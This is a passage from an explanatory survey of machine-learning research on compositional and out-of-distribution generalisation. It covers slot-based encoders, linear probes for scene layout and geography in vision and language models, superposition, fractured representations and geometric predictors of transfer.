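A designer can build this constraint into a decoder by giving each slot its own network and adding the outputs, or penalise the mixed derivatives ∂²f/∂z_k∂z_l during training. The constraint is the same for familiar and new combinations.

For an encoder the corresponding rule is much harder to write down. Take two factors and two pixels, with

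x₁ = z₁² + z₁ − z₂

x₂ = z₂ − z₁²

No term multiplies z₁ by z₂. The encoder that undoes this process is

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₂ + (x₁ + x₂)²

Expanding the square gives the term 2x₁x₂, so the encoder has to multiply the pixels together. A different decoder that satisfies the same rule would need an encoder that computes different products.

Brady and colleagues prove that when an image has as many pixel values as factors, an encoder's derivatives still obey a rule, although a more complicated one. When the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of factors, almost any first and second derivatives an encoder might have at a given image exactly match those of the inverse of some permitted process. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it meets this condition for up to 53 factors. The derivatives are then constrained only along the surface that the possible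 images form, and nobody knows the shape of that surface where the new combinations of factors lie.

A second proof covers the case where images have as many pixel values as factors. It shows that if a family of encoders contains all the inverses it might need and the sum of any two of its members, it can approximate every continuous function, so choosing that architecture rules none of them out. Networks of a fixed size do not strictly meet the condition on sums, but networks do meet it in the limit of large width.

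Both proofs concern what a designer can build in. They do not rule out that an encoder will learn the right function from data, or that the training process happens to favour it.

### Animals on new backgrounds

To test this, Brady and colleagues used 43,520 computer-generated images, each with two animals on a background. There are 32 kinds of animal, 5 colours or textures and 10 backgrounds. They trained encoders from scratch, either to predict labels or as part of an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images. A linear classifier then read the labels from the slots, and an image counted as correct only if it got both animals and the background right. Every model scored at least 99.8% on familiar combinations. On new ones the results were as follows:

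| New combination | Training images | Labels, Slot Attention | Labels, transformer | Autoencoder's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 11,520 | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 27,520 | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Animal and animal | 21,760 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

Random guesses at all three labels would be right about 0.01% of the time. The label-trained encoders did worse than that on new backgrounds, probably because they had learned that certain animals and backgrounds never occur together. For the autoencoder, a linear readout from the same slots fell from 99.9% to 7.9% when only the combinations changed, which shows that a probe can work well on one set of combinations and fail on another.

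The good results for new pairs of animals fit the theory. The animals never overlap, so each pixel depends on a single slot and an encoder has a simpler function to learn. The amount of training data does not explain the pattern, because the models had more images in the texture test and did worse.

Brady and colleagues then used the autoencoder's decoder in two ways. In *search*, the encoder makes a first guess at the slots, and gradient steps adjust them until the decoder reproduces the image. In *replay*, the decoder draws images from shuffled combinations of slots from different training images, and the encoder trains to recover the slots from these new images. Replay raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 7.9% to 83.4%, and search raised it further. Replay was not possible for textures, because each slot holds a whole animal and its texture, but search improved those results too.

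The constraint from the theory explains only a small part of these large gains. With a more flexible decoder and no penalty on interactions, replay still reached 78.5%, just 4.9 points less. Dividing the representation into slots seems to matter more. When Brady and colleagues tried search with a convolutional decoder without slots, accuracy improved much less, although that decoder also differed in architecture.

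Replay also trains the encoder on images of the kind of combination it will meet in the test. The encoder can then label new images without inverting anything, so the decoder only supplies training data. An encoder trained on cut-and-pasted animals might benefit in the same way, but the experiments do not include that comparison. Search is also helped by a term that favours slots the label classifier can identify confidently. Search is slow, taking about five seconds per image at the reported 215 milliseconds per step and 750 steps for a batch of 32 images.

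The assumptions about f may not hold for real photographs. When one object hides another, the image no longer determines all the factors, so f has no inverse. Complex shadows and reflections may also not fit the permitted interactions. Brady and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They say they chose this class of functions because it is the largest for which anyone has proved that generalisation to new combinations is possible, and they reply that an approximate version of the constraint works well in practice. But the flexible decoder's success weakens this reply, because it suggests that the constraint is not the main reason for the improvement.

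When Brady and colleagues replaced the untrained encoder with one pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on new backgrounds rose. It rose further with DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which were trained on much larger datasets. The trend was similar but weaker for textures. An encoder can therefore learn from varied data what is hard for a designer to build in, as the comparisons with CLIP also suggested. The pretrained encoders also differed in architecture and training objective, so Brady and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from the number of images.

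## Decoding scene layout from vision models and geography from language models

The readout that fell from 99.9% to 7.9% on new backgrounds was a linear probe, and its score on familiar images did not predict the drop. Much of the evidence that pretrained models contain the layout of a scene or a map of the world also comes from probe scores on familiar data. Two 2026 studies repeated such probes with stricter comparisons, one on vision models and one on language models.

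### Why a random network passes the test

Suppose a network turns a picture x into d numbers, ψ₁(x) to ψ_d(x), using random weights that nobody has trained. A linear probe estimates the position z of an object as a weighted average of these numbers:

ẑ = (1/d) Σ β_i ψ_i(x)

For many smooth quantities, some choice of weights would give exactly z if the average ran over every possible random feature. With only d features, the probe has a sample of that average, so its error shrinks as the sample grows, much as the error of an opinion poll does. Kutluozen and colleagues use this classical argument to show that the expected squared error over k factors is at most

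k K² R² / d

K is the largest size a feature can have, and R measures how large the weights β must be. For one factor, with K = 1 and R² = 10, a thousand random features reduce the expected squared error to 0.01 or less. A high probe score on a wide network may therefore mean only that the network has many features. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks check whether the probe has memorised its labels, not whether the score comes from the number of features in the network.

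### Three tests of organisation

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast such a network with what they call a *linear world model*, which has the form

f(x) = Wz + μ + ε

In this formula, f(x) is the representation, z holds the factors (rescaled to have unit variance and no correlation with one another), μ is a constant, and ε is everything else, which is uncorrelated with z. The variance of ε can be at most σ² times the variance that the factors contribute. The definition covers only how much of the representation a chosen set of factors accounts for, so it is much narrower than the other uses of "world model".

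The reverse R² described earlier measures that share, and Kutluozen and colleagues call this test *reverse predictivity*. If the ratio is σ², the reverse R² is 1/(1 + σ²). Suppose a representation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, two of which are the factors. A probe recovers both factors perfectly, but the reverse R² is 0.02. The reverse R² may be below 1 even for a well-organised representation, because r factors can move the activations along at most r directions. It therefore cannot exceed the share of variance in the r leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues also report the reverse R² as a fraction of this maximum.

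*Spectral concentration* measures how closely the leading directions follow the factors. It rescales the r leading components to equal variance, then averages the share of each one's variance that is linear in the factors. The remaining test, *transfer*, fits a probe on pictures in one visual style and applies it to pictures in another.

Kutluozen and colleagues also included an untrained network in the two-factor simulation described earlier, in which each network receives the factors as 256 fixed random waves. They fitted probes on factor settings near the centre of the range and tested them on settings further out.

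| Network, 1,024 units wide | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Probe R² outside the fitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.000 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| Untrained | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.892 |

Reading a factor from a direction along which the activations barely vary requires a large weight. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it pushes the factors into the directions with the most variance. This made little difference outside the fitted range, where even the untrained network lost only about a tenth of its score.

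### Object positions in six vision transformers

To test real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, one under water and one in the Wild West. Every scene has four people and two animals, and the same twelve position coordinates determine the layout in both styles. The team probed six pretrained vision transformers and an untrained copy of each. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, DeiT from class labels and CLIP from captions.

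| Model (pretrained / untrained) | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
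| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Pretraining multiplies the reverse score by at least seven, a much larger effect than the ordinary probe shows. Even so, every pretrained model falls well short of a linear world model. Results were similar on photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, where pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and untrained ones reached 7% to 11%.

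A linear probe on the raw pixels of the cartoon scenes, shrunk to 32 × 32, reaches an R² of 0.995, higher than on any of the six models. The pixels' reverse score is 42% of its ceiling, also higher than any in the table. Each object moves within its own lane, so a few pixels are enough to locate it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count a world model as learned only if nothing equally simple can read it from the input, so these positions do not meet their standard. An untrained transformer scrambles information that the pixels contained, and much of the advantage of pretraining on the first two measures may come from preserving it.

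The pixel comparison does not cover transfer, so transfer is the most informative column. On transfer, five of the six pretrained models clearly beat their untrained copies, and CLIP barely does. But the transfer scores are low. At a correlation of 0.46, even a rescaled prediction explains only about a fifth of the variance, compared with nine tenths within one style, although only the drawing style has changed. Ranking the models by reverse score also does not match their ranking on transfer, since the large DINOv3 has the lowest reverse score of the six and the best transfer. Kutluozen and colleagues expect directions from poorly organised representations to degrade under shift, but say this remains to be tested.

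Reliability also varied between factors within one model. In an earlier set of drawings, each with a single face, the researchers fitted probes on part of a factor's range and tested them beyond it. For face size, the R² was 0.96 with the pretrained DINOv3 and 0.20 with the untrained copy. For skin hue, it was below zero with both. When two faces could appear anywhere in the picture, no factor had an R² above about 0.45, even on familiar data.

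High reverse scores can mislead too. On 3D Shapes, a set of images of plain objects in coloured rooms, untrained DINOv3 scored 0.67 and the pretrained model 0.11. Position, size and colour account for most of the pixel variation in these images, so an untrained network whose representations stay close to its input scores well. Low scores are also ambiguous, because the tests are linear and a model may represent a factor along a curve. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits such a curve to release dates in a language model.

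### Place and date in Llama-2

In language models, the input is a name, and no pixel locates the object. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave names of places, people and works to Llama-2, a family of open-weight language models. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude, or for a date. These are the R² values on names the probe had not seen:

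| What the probe predicts | Items | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Coordinates, places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Coordinates, places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
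| Publication date, news headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Scores dropped when Gurnee and Tegmark put ten random tokens before a place's name, and dropped less when they wrote the name in capitals. The readout is therefore sensitive to changes that do not affect where the place is.

A probe could produce a fair world map even if the model only had a separate feature for each country. It could multiply each feature by that country's coordinates, which it would have learned from its training labels. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, their error measure is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when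 countries were left out. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the centre of the map but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial directions and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted the results but rejected the interpretation, arguing that correlation with space or time does not make something a causal model. Gurnee and Tegmark do have some causal evidence. In the 7B model, they found a neuron whose activation correlated 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model prompts stating that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at various values, which changed the predicted decade in each case. Setting one "space neuron" to zero worsened the model's predictions most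 where the next word depended on a place's climate class. These experiments establish that the model uses something related to date and place, at least on ordinary text, but not that it uses the whole map recovered by the probe.

### Static word vectors as a control

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the worldwide place and year-of-death probes using static word vectors instead of a language model. A *static word vector* is a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Each name was represented by the average of its words' vectors, such as those for "Caspian" and "sea". Three standard sets of vectors gave R² values of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2 scores around 0.9 for coordinates and 0.8 for year of death, so word vectors gave more than half of its R² on both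 without any network processing the name.

The vocabulary suggests how this works. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while names of places further west have vectors closer to those of American university names. None of these words specifies a coordinate, but a place name's similarity to some of them correlates with one of the place's coordinates at up to 0.45.

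Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why a *linear* probe suffices. Let P_ij be how often words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j how common each is. Word-vector methods in effect build a table of

log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

and keep its strongest patterns of variation. Suppose the entry for two years depends only on how far apart they are, so that 1910 goes with 1920 as 1950 goes with 1960. Then the patterns must be waves along the timeline. The slowest wave separates early years from late ones, each faster wave adds resolution, and a weighted sum of waves gives the year. Places work the same way in two dimensions.

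The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together, because many other words vary with the season. They attribute this to a hidden variable, time of year, that influences the whole vocabulary. Texts have these statistics because places and events are near or far from one another, and a compressed record of the statistics contains a rough map. This makes the contrast between "word statistics" and "a map" less sharp.

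### What the language model adds

An average of word vectors cannot identify which person or place a name refers to, so Barenholtz also tested *entity vectors*. These are static too, and there is one for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The comparison below covers places and people that have such a vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller open language model. The correlations measure how well each probe orders places within a country, or people within a century.

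| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within country | Median error | R², year of death | Correlation within century | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 years |
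| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 years |

Entity vectors match Pythia on coordinates and come close to Llama-2 on year of death. The comparison favours the entity vectors in one respect, because the researcher supplies each entity's identity, while a language model has to work it out from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. But R² understates the language models' precision. Pythia's typical error on places is half that of the entity vectors, although their R² is about the same.

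Barenholtz argues that most of the language models' advantage over word vectors comes from sorting items into broad groups. Predicting each place's latitude as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96, and predicting year of death from the century alone gives almost 1.00. Within a country or century, every representation orders items poorly, though a real map or timeline should order them well.

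How much better depends on its precision. Suppose a probe reads a continuous but blurred scale, with errors that have nothing to do with borders or centuries. If a share g of the variance lies between groups, the correlation within groups should be

r = √[ (1 − g) R² / (1 − g R²) ]

For year of death, g is 0.996, so an R² of 0.82 should give a correlation of about 0.13. The correlation is 0.12 for Llama-2 and 0.14 for entity vectors, which should also reach about 0.13. A timeline with a typical error of 84 years could not order people well within a century, so this result does not distinguish a blurred timeline from sorting by century. For latitude, g is 0.96, and the correlations are lower than expected: 0.36 rather than about 0.49 for Llama-2, and 0.07 rather than 0.19 for the averaged word vectors. The latitude results support the argument better, since part of the accuracy does seem to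 come from recognising the country, more so for word vectors than for Llama-2.

Another of Barenholtz's experiments suggests that Llama-2 contains more geography than its main probe uses. He removed from the activations everything linearly predictable from the country. A new probe could no longer tell countries apart, but it ordered places within them with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed whatever the averaged word vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So most of this finer ordering is not linearly predictable from those vectors. Using it would have reduced the original probe's loss only slightly, because errors between countries dominate that loss.

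Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and every representation predicted the missing coordinates less accurately than using the average of those coordinates would have. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, its typical longitude error was 152 degrees, compared with 8 degrees across random splits. Missing time periods were easier to predict when the remaining data included both earlier and later periods. Llama-2's median error was then 97 to 133 years, compared with 101 for random splits, but it was 509 years when the earliest period was left out and 337 when the latest was.

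Llama-2 may still have a map, because the probe tested on the missing Americas had no training examples from that range of longitudes, and Gurnee and Tegmark had already found that their probes memorise the conversion to degrees. But a score on randomly chosen places cannot support a claim about a region missing from the probe's training data, and in that respect Llama-2 resembled the word vectors. Its remaining advantages over them are a smaller typical error, better ordering within countries, some ability to bridge a missing period, and the ability to infer from a name which entity is meant. Barenholtz tested no Llama-2 model larger than 7B, and his control does not address the neuron experiments.

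### New combinations of features

In the map experiments, the probe failed on values outside its training range. A probe can also fail when every feature is familiar but the combination is new. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) traces this second failure to *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions. A network can do this if only a few features are active at a time.

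For example, three features might share a two-dimensional representation. Each feature adds an arrow whose length is the feature's strength, z₁, z₂ or z₃, between 0 and 1. The arrows point 120 degrees apart, so equal amounts of all three cancel out. In the training data, either features 1 and 2 occur together or features 2 and 3 do, and the label is "yes" if z₁ exceeds 0.5. A linear probe that outputs +1 for a full-strength arrow 1 and 0 for arrow 2 must output −1 for a full-strength arrow 3. Its output is z₁ when features 1 and 2 are active and −z₃ when features 2 and 3 are, so a threshold of 0.5 gets every training label right.

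When features 1 and 3 occur together, the probe computes z₁ − z₃. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, the result is 0.3 and the probe wrongly answers "no". If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the inputs it should label "yes". The representation still contains all the information, because any point in the plane lies between one pair of neighbouring arrows, which identifies the two active features. However, finding that pair requires a nonlinear operation.

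Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that, ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions for a million features with 100 active at once, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions.

One nonlinear method is the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and re-expresses each activation as a sum of a few of them. In simulations with up to 10,000 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld some combinations of features from training and tested on those. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe. A slower method, which searches for the best few directions for each input, was about 97% accurate at every number of features when given the true dictionary. When it had to learn the dictionary, it was 92% accurate with up to 500 features, compared with 83%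 for the linear probe, but it was less accurate than the probe with more features. Giving the slower method a sparse autoencoder's dictionary did not help much, because the learned directions were wrong.

The slow search averaged 95.8% over eight text-classification tasks on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, compared with 95.6% for the linear probe and 94.6% for the sparse autoencoder. These tests used familiar kinds of text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts, so they have shown the failure on new combinations only in simulation.

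Conversely, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove what a representation of k yes-or-no concepts must look like if probes do carry over. In one of their settings, the probe trains on a single starting combination and the k others that differ from it in one concept. With ten concepts, that is 11 combinations out of 1,024. Suppose the probe then labels every combination correctly, and would assign the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it had used. The representation must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and changing different concepts must move it in perpendicular directions. The three arrows in the example violate the requirement of perpendicular directions, since two dimensions cannot contain three of them.

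The theorem's requirement that probes give identical probabilities whichever training set is used is strict, and a probe could label all the combinations correctly without meeting it. The experiments are therefore needed to show that the theorem is relevant. Uselis and colleagues found the structure only partly present in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, and probes labelled unseen combinations more accurately in models that came closer to it. This links how a representation is arranged to performance under a particular shift, which the reverse scores of the six transformers did not do.

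### Controls for a claim about unfamiliar data

A probe result first needs baselines on the same items: the raw input, an untrained copy of the network and, for text, static word vectors. Barenholtz proposes reporting both the size and the kind of advantage over word vectors, because sorting items more finely by country is different from a new ability to locate them within a country. When the decoded factor falls into groups, the baselines should include a predictor given only the group. Kutluozen and colleagues would also report the reverse score, with its ceiling, and transfer between conditions.

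The data split should then match the shift in question. A random split is suitable for testing new items of familiar kinds, but claims about new regions or new combinations require leaving those regions or combinations out of the training data. Barenholtz also suggests testing items whose word associations conflict with the facts. Paris, Texas, would be an example because its name is associated with France.

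If the old probe fails on the new data, researchers should fit another there. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still decodable but has moved or changed scale. This is much more reassuring about what the representation contains than about the model's behaviour, because the model's later layers, like the old probe, have fixed weights and do not adjust to the new data. The old probe's failure is therefore a reason to test whether those layers fail too, though they may read the factor along a different direction.

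Even if a probe transfers perfectly to unfamiliar inputs, researchers would still need to intervene on the model's representations of those inputs. Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment on a time neuron comes closest among these studies, but they changed the neuron's activation only in ordinary sentences about famous works.

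## Predicting failure from the geometry of internal representations

A probe tests for a factor the researcher chose in advance, such as latitude or release date. Other researchers study how a whole representation is organised and try to predict from this whether a model will perform well on unfamiliar inputs. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that good performance is weak evidence of good organisation. Their evidence comes mainly from pairs of small networks that produce the same image.

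### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each network produces a single image when run on every pixel. Its inputs are the pixel's x and y coordinates and distance from the centre, and its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Recording any hidden unit's activation at every pixel, and colouring high values blue and low values red, produces an image of that unit.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and chose which ones to breed. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated the weights of the networks that generated the chosen images, and sometimes added units or connections. Visitors followed whatever looked interesting and eventually bred an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained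 it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, and the two images look identical.

The hidden units of the two networks differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. One weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink, whereas changing a weight in the trained network smears or breaks the image.

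They call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, and *entangled*, because things that ought to vary separately affect one another. A *unified, factored* representation encodes each regularity once and keeps independent factors separate. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations.

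A tidy representation can look messy if its features lie along combinations of units. To test whether this explained the difference between the networks, Kumar and colleagues redrew the activations along their principal components and changed the weights in random directions. The difference remained. However, the weight test favours the evolved network, because Picbreeder's visitors kept the images whose mutated offspring they liked, and so in effect selected networks that respond well to changes in their weights.

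The skull example also involves no distribution shift. The two networks give the same output for every pixel, so they draw the skull equally reliably. Any practical difference between them can appear only when someone changes the networks or uses them on other inputs.

### Extending and retraining a network

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function y = |x| to show what such a difference could be. A network can compute it exactly as

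|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

If an early layer computes |x|, every later layer treats x and −x alike, and the formula is right for every x. A network trained on examples between −1 and 1 fits them but does not continue the pattern outside that range. A repeating triangle wave also matches |x| between −1 and 1, and a network could represent that wave just as neatly. Neat organisation therefore does not guarantee the right answer out of distribution, because several neat rules may fit the training data.

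Their experiments measured how much each network forgot when retrained on positive x only. They moved the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps, and after 20 rounds measured the error on negative x. The hand-built network forgot much less than the SGD-trained ones. But when the new target was a sawtooth wave, which breaks the symmetry, the hand-built network forgot more than the SGD-trained ones. Results for the Picbreeder images were similar. Retraining only the region around the mouth left the rest of the evolved skull intact through 30 rounds, but both kinds of network forgot badly when the target was an arbitrary X painted on one side.

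The slope and mouth targets favoured the well-organised networks, which could reach them by small, coherent changes. Lehman and Stanley therefore also used an image-editing model to make new targets, a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The evolved network kept its advantage on these, although not every target they tried worked equally well. Adding spare units to the evolved networks increased forgetting on every task. The widened networks still drew the original images, so this result supports the claim that organisation matters.

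Gradient descent can also produce more regular networks than the trained skull network. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed units whose activation patterns nearly duplicated another unit's. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. To score the result, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the image still showed, say, a skull. Three standard pruning methods scored zero, while theirs scored above zero on all three images tested, with a peak at a particular depth for each image. The score also counts weights that have hardly any effect, so it measures stability more than meaningful control.

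Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, encourage regularity during training with a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. The main network is penalised when reconstruction fails. On an image of a butterfly, this made the hidden units visibly more regular. They also tested a transformer on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve the others. One ordinary run fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve 99% of the unseen ones. With the penalty, the median number of steps fell by a factor of about 12. The unseen problems came from the same table of divisions, so this is faster generalisation in distribution.

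Human choices may not be essential either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's visitors with vision-language models and examined a skull image that evolved this way. Most changes to the weights of the network that generated it still produced something like a skull, but no single weight controlled a feature such as the mouth.

### From small networks to large models

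Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same defect, but their evidence for this conjecture is mostly behavioural. When asked to add up pencils, pens and erasers, GPT-3 gave the right total in all three trials. When asked the same question about chickens, ducks and geese, it was wrong all three times. A model with one mechanism for counting should do equally well with either set of objects. GPT-4 no longer makes this error, which could mean that it has a single mechanism or only that it covers more cases. We can't tell which from its answers alone.

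Kumar and colleagues' newer example is weaker. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. They call the tasks identical, but a sentence has grammar to preserve, and some of the model's errors look like attempts to preserve it. They also cite studies that bear more directly on fracture because they look inside the models. In these studies, language models do arithmetic with a collection of rough rules, each covering a certain range of numbers.

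Other findings suggest that large models are more neatly organized than the trained skull network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with individual neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main meaning. He puts the share at about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, the estimate quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything* is roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that knowing some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

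These results are stronger evidence against entanglement than against fracture. A model could have one neuron for counting pencils and another for counting geese, each with a single clear meaning, and still lack a general ability to count. In a related reply to Cammarata, Sheppard and colleagues argue that describing representations is different from evaluating them. Neither side has shown how the organisation of a large model's representations relates to its accuracy on unfamiliar data.

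### Measuring the shape of a class

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) look for a number, computed from familiar data alone, that predicts how well a network will do on unfamiliar data. Their approach is more statistical and is modelled on medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before they understood the mechanism.

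They record the activations in the last layer before the classifier's output. All the pictures of cats give a cloud of points there, and all the pictures of dogs give another. Each cloud, with the space between its points filled in, is an *object manifold*. To measure how easily a straight cut separates the manifolds, Chou and colleagues imagine projecting them onto randomly chosen subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which they remain separable at least half the time, so a low value means the classes are far from overlapping. For P classes, it breaks down into three quantities:

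N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

D is the *effective dimensionality*, R the effective radius and Ψ the *effective utility*. All three depend on *anchor points*, the points of a manifold that matter most for separating it from the others, much like the support vectors of a support vector machine. Each random direction t, drawn from a bell curve in every coordinate, picks out an anchor point s in each class. Write s as s₀ + s₁, where s₀ is the class's average anchor point and s₁ is the deviation from it. If the classes are spheres that vary independently of one another, the definitions reduce to these averages over t and over the classes:

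D = average of (⟨s₁, t⟩ / ‖s₁‖)²

R = √(average of ‖s₁‖² / ‖s₀‖²)

Ψ = average of (⟨s₁, t⟩ / ⟨s, t⟩)²

Suppose one network's representations of cats vary equally in ten directions and its representations of dogs in ten others. Within each class's ten directions, s₁ lines up with t, and each coordinate of t has an average square of 1, so D is 10. Let R be 1 and Ψ be 0.91. Then N_crit is 2 × 10 / (0.91 × 2), or about 11. A second network represents each class in only five directions, with the same R and a Ψ of 0.83, so its N_crit is about 6.

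The second network separates cats from dogs more easily, but Chou and colleagues would expect it to do worse on new kinds of animal. The directions it discarded might include coat pattern, which helps to tell a leopard from a lynx but not a cat from a dog. Utility falls when a network keeps compressing its classes without making them easier to separate, and it approaches zero if each class shrinks to a point. Low values of both D and Ψ therefore suggest that a representation has become too specialised to its training classes.

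### Forecasts for networks trained on CIFAR-10

To test this, Chou and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They used five families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and EfficientNet) and two optimisers, SGD and AdamW. For each combination they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network reached over 99% accuracy on its training data and between 88% and 95% on test data.

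The OOD data were photographs from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet of classes the networks had not been trained on. Each network had outputs only for its ten training classes, so Chou and colleagues froze it and fitted a new linear classifier to its representations of the photographs. OOD accuracy here therefore measures how well the new classes can be decoded from the representations, not how the original classifier behaves.

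In-distribution accuracy correlated only weakly with this OOD accuracy, and so did simple statistics such as the share of active units. Effective dimensionality and utility correlated with it strongly across architectures, network sizes, optimisers and both OOD datasets. They did so whether Chou and colleagues computed them from training or from test pictures. A much simpler measure, the *participation ratio*, also did well. It uses the variances λ of one class's cloud along its principal components:

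(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

The ratio is 10 when ten variances are equal and close to 1 when one variance dominates. It does not measure how the classes are separated, so dimensionality alone seems to carry much of the predictive signal.

The result did not extend to corrupted images. When Chou and colleagues added noise, fog or compression to photographs of the original ten classes, they could test the networks directly, without fitting a new classifier. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor in these tests, though not always a reliable one. The geometric measures predict which representations will be useful for new classes, but these experiments give no evidence that they predict whether a classifier will keep recognising the old classes when the images change.

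They also apply only when comparing networks with similar in-distribution accuracy. An untrained network has very high dimensionality but generalises poorly, so selecting for higher dimensionality would favour it over any trained network.

### Twenty pairs of ImageNet models

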